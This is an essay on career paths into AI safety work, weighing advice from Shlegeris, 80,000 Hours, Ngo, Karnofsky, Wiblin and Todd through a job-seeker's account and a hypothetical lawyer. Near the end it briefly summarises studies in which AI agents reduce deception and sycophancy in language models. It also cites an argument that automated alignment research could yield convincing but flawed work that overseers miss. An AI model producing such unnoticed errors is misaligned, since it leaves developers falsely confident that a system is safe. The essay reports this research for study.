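*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes something very like Shlegeris's plan. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, decided in late 2025 to move into AI safety. Marais did unpaid work for two AI safety organisations, redesigning one's events page after researching what its users needed, and rebranding and rebuilding the other's website, with a database for managing signatures. Marais also took courses, went to conferences and got career advice, and people kept saying that the field needed Marais's skills. After six months of treating paid work "like a side project", Marais had some promising leads but no contract.

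One case can't give a success rate, and six months isn't long for a change of career. But Marais had the skills in Shlegeris's title example and was as flexible as Shlegeris could have asked, so the account shows that these are not always enough. The example is also dated, because building web apps quickly is a less scarce skill than it was in 2019, now that AI coding tools can do much of the work. Marais used one of these tools, Claude Code, to rebuild the second site.

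People often advised Marais to write publicly to show commitment and clear thinking. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared Marais's doubts about this advice. He thought applicants should instead give employers clear evidence that they are good at the job they want, and for most jobs an essay doesn't provide that. A web developer can show an employer a website, but West admitted that generalists find this harder because much of their work leaves nothing to show.

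West had trouble on the hiring side too. When a commenter said that employers should ask for *highly skilled* generalists, he replied that he didn't know how. Putting "senior" in the job title deters talented young people. Asking for people who have already done the job excludes those who could learn it, and asking for people who think they could do it mostly tests their confidence. Referrals from people he trusts work well, but relying on them means he doesn't hire from outside his circle. Mark Aiken objected that if everyone recruits this way, the same people just swap jobs in a game of "musical chairs".

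### Who bears the risk?

Flexibility mainly benefits the organisation and the people it helps, while most of the burden falls on the applicant, who saves up, quits a secure job, works unpaid to prove their commitment and may join a project that folds. An employer that makes a bad hire loses money and time, but the applicant may struggle to pay rent. Shlegeris's advice to have savings is sensible for those who can follow it, though some people can't.

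Karen Maria Alston, replying to Marais, wondered whether the system was selecting people who could withstand long periods of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Alston's mentor was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn an income. Marais thought some selection of this kind might be appropriate in a field that depends on a small pool of donors. But tolerance for going unpaid is a poor test of whether someone can do work such as running a payroll, and selecting for it probably screens out many of the experienced managers employers say they want.

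Organisations could take on more of this risk by paying people while both sides find out whether they fit. The IAPS fellowship now has an applied track aimed partly at people from operations, events and grantmaking, and pays $18,000 for three months, or $24,000 for senior fellows. Marais has suggested that organisations use more freelancers. A grantmaker who commented on *AI safety should hire more freelancers for generalist work* liked the idea but pointed out that somebody has to define the project and vet the freelancer, and that careful vetting is hard to justify for a short job. The organisations that most need help may therefore be the least able to arrange it. Until they can, a web developer who follows Shlegeris's advice should decide in advance how many months of searching they can afford, and keep enough paid work to go back to.

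## How the post compares with other career advice, and what it means for AI safety careers now

Shlegeris extends 80,000 Hours' advice more than he opposes it. He adds an account of how someone outside its top careers has to behave differently from their colleagues.

Within months 80,000 Hours was giving similar advice. It posted *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours’ priority paths* on the Forum in June 2020, and a revised version on its own site that August. The list includes historians, security experts, assistants to people doing very valuable work, and people who give legal advice to effective altruist organisations. 80,000 Hours warned that people may need to think "especially critically and creatively" in careers where nobody has studied how to have a large impact and few colleagues share their idea of impact. It also worried that some non-technical jobs at AI companies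 would only appear to help with safety. Shlegeris had made much the same points about judgement, but there is no evidence that he influenced the list. 80,000 Hours says it asked six advisers which careers people undervalued, and it doesn't credit his essay.

There is also little conflict over the passage about anthropologists that Shlegeris quoted. 80,000 Hours now directs the passage at people who already have strong skills, and suggests that they ask experts on a pressing problem how to use them. This gives a working anthropologist a reason to look for useful work, but gives a student who happens to like anthropology little reason to enter the field.

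### Is success by a field's own standards enough?

Other writers' advice conflicted more with Shlegeris's. Nine months before his essay, Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, argued in *The career and the community* (2019) that effective altruists overrated jobs at their own organisations for new graduates. Ngo thought most graduates should spend at least their first few years building career capital elsewhere, where they would find most of the best mentors and meet people the movement didn't yet know. He also thought a new graduate might be a net loss to an employer for the first six months to two years, while someone who came back later with real experience could plausibly be more than ten times as valuable. He said he was very unsure of both numbers.

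Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, went further in June 2021. He advised people to choose an aptitude, a type of skill they can build in many jobs and later apply to important problems. He also advised them to judge their progress largely by ordinary success. For someone who helps run organisations, that means raises, promotions and colleagues who would give a glowing reference. He told academics to put a lot of weight on traditional success early on, even when choosing research topics, instead of trying too hard to produce work that bears directly on the long-term future.

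If Shlegeris's engineer goes to work on secure computation and soon gets promoted into something else, the career is going well by Karnofsky's test. Shlegeris gives that promotion as an example of how the plan could fail. They differ even more over historians, because Shlegeris thinks the traditional standards of a history department will produce the wrong kind of historian.

Karnofsky and Shlegeris disagree less than this suggests, because Karnofsky has a different test for people who research the movement's big questions. These researchers should be able to keep working without supervision, make several new points that matter, and find that people whose judgement they respect agree. He guesses that someone very well suited to this could mostly meet the test in a year of full-time work. Shlegeris would probably accept that test for his self-directed experts.

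For everyone else, the answer seems to depend on what the field rewards. A law firm promotes people whose contracts hold up and whose clients trust them, and a nonprofit wants the same from its lawyer, so ordinary success in law is good evidence that someone could do useful work. It is much weaker evidence in a field that rewards something other than the useful work. In any field, success doesn't show whether a person will ever do that work. Ngo also warned that many people keep building career capital without using it.

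### A few organisations or four billion jobs?

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thought that people who wanted to improve the long-term future were fixated on a handful of employers. In *Consider a wider range of jobs, paths and problems* (2020), he pointed out that the world has about four billion jobs and called it crazy to consider five at a time. 80,000 Hours' own job board then listed 374 openings aimed at the long-term future, only 131 of them in AI. Many were at places with no connection to effective altruism. Wiblin still thought that anyone who could get a job at DeepMind or Open Philanthropy should probably take it.

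Some people focus on a few organisations because they expect those organisations to do most of the good. Adam Scholl asked whether Wiblin thought these people were wrong about impact, or only that too many people were applying. Gavin Taylor suggested a third possibility, that impact might be very concentrated, but in organisations that nobody has yet identified or founded. If so, people who spread out would sometimes find or start one.

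Concentration matters less to an applicant than Scholl's question suggests. Ignoring what the runner-up would do instead,

gain from taking a job = good this person does in it − good the runner-up would have done in it

Suppose a job at a famous AI safety organisation does 100 units of good, and the runner-up would have done 95. The person who gets it adds 5. A job at an obscure government agency might do only 10 units, but if nobody else would have done the useful part of it, the person adds all 10. So the obscure job could be the better choice even if nearly all the good came from five organisations. Ngo had asked how much worse the sixth-best applicant to Open Philanthropy was than the fifth. If the runner-up would have done little good, the job at the famous organisation is clearly the better choice. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether employers' reports of nearly empty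 shortlists are right.

Another commenter, Luis Mota, agreed with Wiblin but knew too little about the careers outside the top recommendations to plan for them. Mota had found far more material on why to choose a path than on how to follow it. Shlegeris's post offers the practical help that Wiblin's mostly lacks.

### A corporate lawyer who is worried about AI

Imagine a 42-year-old corporate lawyer who has practised for fifteen years, is good at her job, and has recently become convinced that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

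Ngo would presumably say that she has already done the first part, since she has the contacts, credentials and savings that he wanted graduates to acquire. The remaining risk is that she keeps acquiring more. Wiblin would tell her to look beyond the legal departments of a few well-known AI companies, perhaps at regulators or at policy institutes she has never heard of.

Karnofsky names corporate law among the skills that help organisations run, though he thinks lawyers would find it harder than most to switch to another specialism. He would take the lawyer's good reputation at her firm as a sign that she is on track. If she couldn't find a suitable job, he would want her to donate, talk to colleagues about the issue, and stay ready to take a large pay cut when something came up. He thinks someone who is excellent at their work and ready to move will often do more good in expectation than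 someone performing less well in a supposedly top career.

Shlegeris would ask a lawyer considering AI safety work what she would do that another lawyer wouldn't. She could become the only lawyer at a small AI safety organisation and also handle the lease, the visas and whatever else needs doing, with her employer supplying most of the judgement. Or she could work out for herself how the law should assign liability when an AI agent causes harm. She would need to guess which legal questions will matter in a few years, and to know people who could tell her if she had guessed badly. If she stayed at her firm and drafted contracts for AI safety organisations at the usual rates, he would probably say that they could have hired another lawyer to do the same work.

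None of the four would object if she left for a good job in AI safety. Their advice to a 22-year-old law student would vary more. Ngo and Karnofsky could readily recommend several years at a large commercial firm, while Shlegeris would first want to know what the training was for. All four were writing when there seemed to be more time for several years of training.

### The move to AI in 2025

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it spread its effort over many others. On 20 March 2025 it announced, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can. It thought AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025),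 on the 80,000 Hours site, kept that date until early 2026 and now says "within the next decade". 80,000 Hours considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period a probability above 50%.

As a result, 80,000 Hours planned to do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. It kept its old articles online and set a higher bar for listing jobs outside AI. It also said that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI, and mentioned Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good as organisations that cover other areas.

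This changes who has a non-standard career in Shlegeris's sense. Many of the people he had in mind, such as operations staff, communicators and lawyers, can now find a recommended version of their job in AI safety. Someone who wants to work on nuclear weapons or the history of social movements now has less in common with the recommended careers, and gets less new advice from the people who recommend them. By Shlegeris's reasoning, that person needs better judgement now than in 2019.

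### How long should someone prepare?

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, published a new career guide, *80,000 Hours*, in May 2026. In an 80,000 Hours interview about the guide, he described three scenarios for AI progress. In the fastest, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030. In the second, a shortage of computing power or another bottleneck delays automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop producing gains and progress may stall for decades.

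Some people argue that everyone should plan for the fastest scenario, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would count for more. Todd takes this argument seriously but points out that a student who has just started college can do very little by 2029. He thinks someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. So he suggests averaging the two views and planning for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario.

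Todd describes ability to help as a rising curve and the leverage of the work as a falling one, and says that the best year is where they cross. That isn't quite right, because the curves have different units and could cross anywhere, depending on how one draws them. A simple version of the idea is

impact after *t* years of preparation = *A*(*t*) × *L*(*t*)

where *A* is how much the person can contribute by then and *L* is how much good each unit of contribution still does, allowing for the chance that it comes too late. Another year of preparation is worthwhile as long as it raises *A* by a larger factor than the one by which *L* falls.

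A graduate who could become ten times more useful over ten years, or about 26% more useful each year, should keep preparing unless leverage falls by more than about 21% a year. For a hundredfold gain, the threshold is about 37%. The lawyer might become only 5% more useful with each further year at her firm, so she should leave if leverage is falling by even 5% a year. These rates are guesses, but they show why Todd tells younger people to aim at the medium scenario and says established people can focus on the fast one.

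Plans that take decades lose the most value. When 80,000 Hours posted its list in 2020, a commenter suggested specialising in countries that might become important in twenty to fifty years, such as Indonesia. Many effective altruists were in their twenties, and people in such careers tended to have most of their impact in their forties and fifties. The plan is still reasonable if AI progress stalls, but in the other two scenarios the expertise would probably come too late. Rozendal's 10 or 20 years of ordinary work before doing much good have the same problem.

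Todd doesn't want people to act as though nothing after the next three years matters. In its current guide, 80,000 Hours lists both neglecting career capital and waiting too long to have an impact as common ways to sabotage a career, and a person can avoid one of these mistakes by making the other.

### A career change in three months

An 80,000 Hours adviser who has spoken with hundreds of people about working on AI risk thinks that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can move into the field within three months. The adviser recommends starting with a few dozen hours of reading, enough to hold a sensible half-hour conversation about the main problems with someone at a conference. The next steps are small projects to test what one is good at, conversations with people in the field, and a lot of applications. Todd recommends much the same plan, and also suggests asking people at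 a target organisation how to be in the best position for a job there in three months.

The adviser says that almost everyone they had advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. This leaves out people who followed the steps and found nothing, so it doesn't show how often the steps work. Emily Marais did most of these things for six months without getting a contract. The adviser does say that people without relevant experience may first need a year in another job, and Todd says that many AI safety jobs are very competitive.

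Three months is also far too short to become an expert, but the plan is mostly for people who already are. The lawyer would spend the three months learning about AI risk and meeting people, and would otherwise rely on fifteen years of practice. Todd told 80,000 Hours that the field needs "lots of lawyers", and even historians and economists. An experienced historian could act on that in 2026, but a student who started a history PhD that year would probably finish after 2030, and might by then be the kind of historian Shlegeris didn't want.

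Todd suggests that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill wherever they can, such as at a start-up, in government or working on a different cause. Ngo gave similar advice in 2019, when people had much more time to follow it.

### Will good judgement stay scarce?

Shlegeris thought most people lacked good judgement. If AI systems can supply that judgement, or do the research without it, someone could waste several years trying to acquire it. Two teams published relevant results in August 2026.

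In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy, while keeping the models' general abilities largely intact. The agents' best methods worked, including on a test the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the human researchers 20%. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

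The contest was uneven, since the agents could test and improve their methods repeatedly and the researchers had only one attempt. But agents would have that advantage in real work too, so the result is still discouraging for anyone who plans to contribute by thinking of ways to raise an easily measured score. It is less discouraging for people who are good at spotting the important questions, the first item on Shlegeris's list, because humans had decided that these ten faults mattered and built benchmarks for them before the agents began.

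Much of alignment research has no such benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automating such research could be dangerous even if the AI systems doing it aren't trying to sabotage it. On vague tasks that are hard to check, they could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a new system was safe when it wasn't. If that is right, people who can find such errors will become more valuable as automated research grows.

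Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgement more directly. They asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

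With so few pairs, a model that only guessed would reach 60% in about one attempt in 25. One reader objected that neither side had a proper chance, because the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

A bigger difficulty for anyone choosing a career is that Baig and colleagues measured agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether the preferred projects turned out better. A model with excellent judgement could score badly if the researchers share mistaken preferences. Even if the researchers are right, the result shows only that *experienced* researchers judge proposals better than the models the team tested. It doesn't show that someone with three months of reading would, or that such a person could reach the experienced researchers' level before the models did.

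The lawyer has a better case for her own judgement on tasks neither team tested AI systems on, such as telling which clause a regulator will enforce, or persuading the founder of a small organisation to drop a plan that would get it sued.
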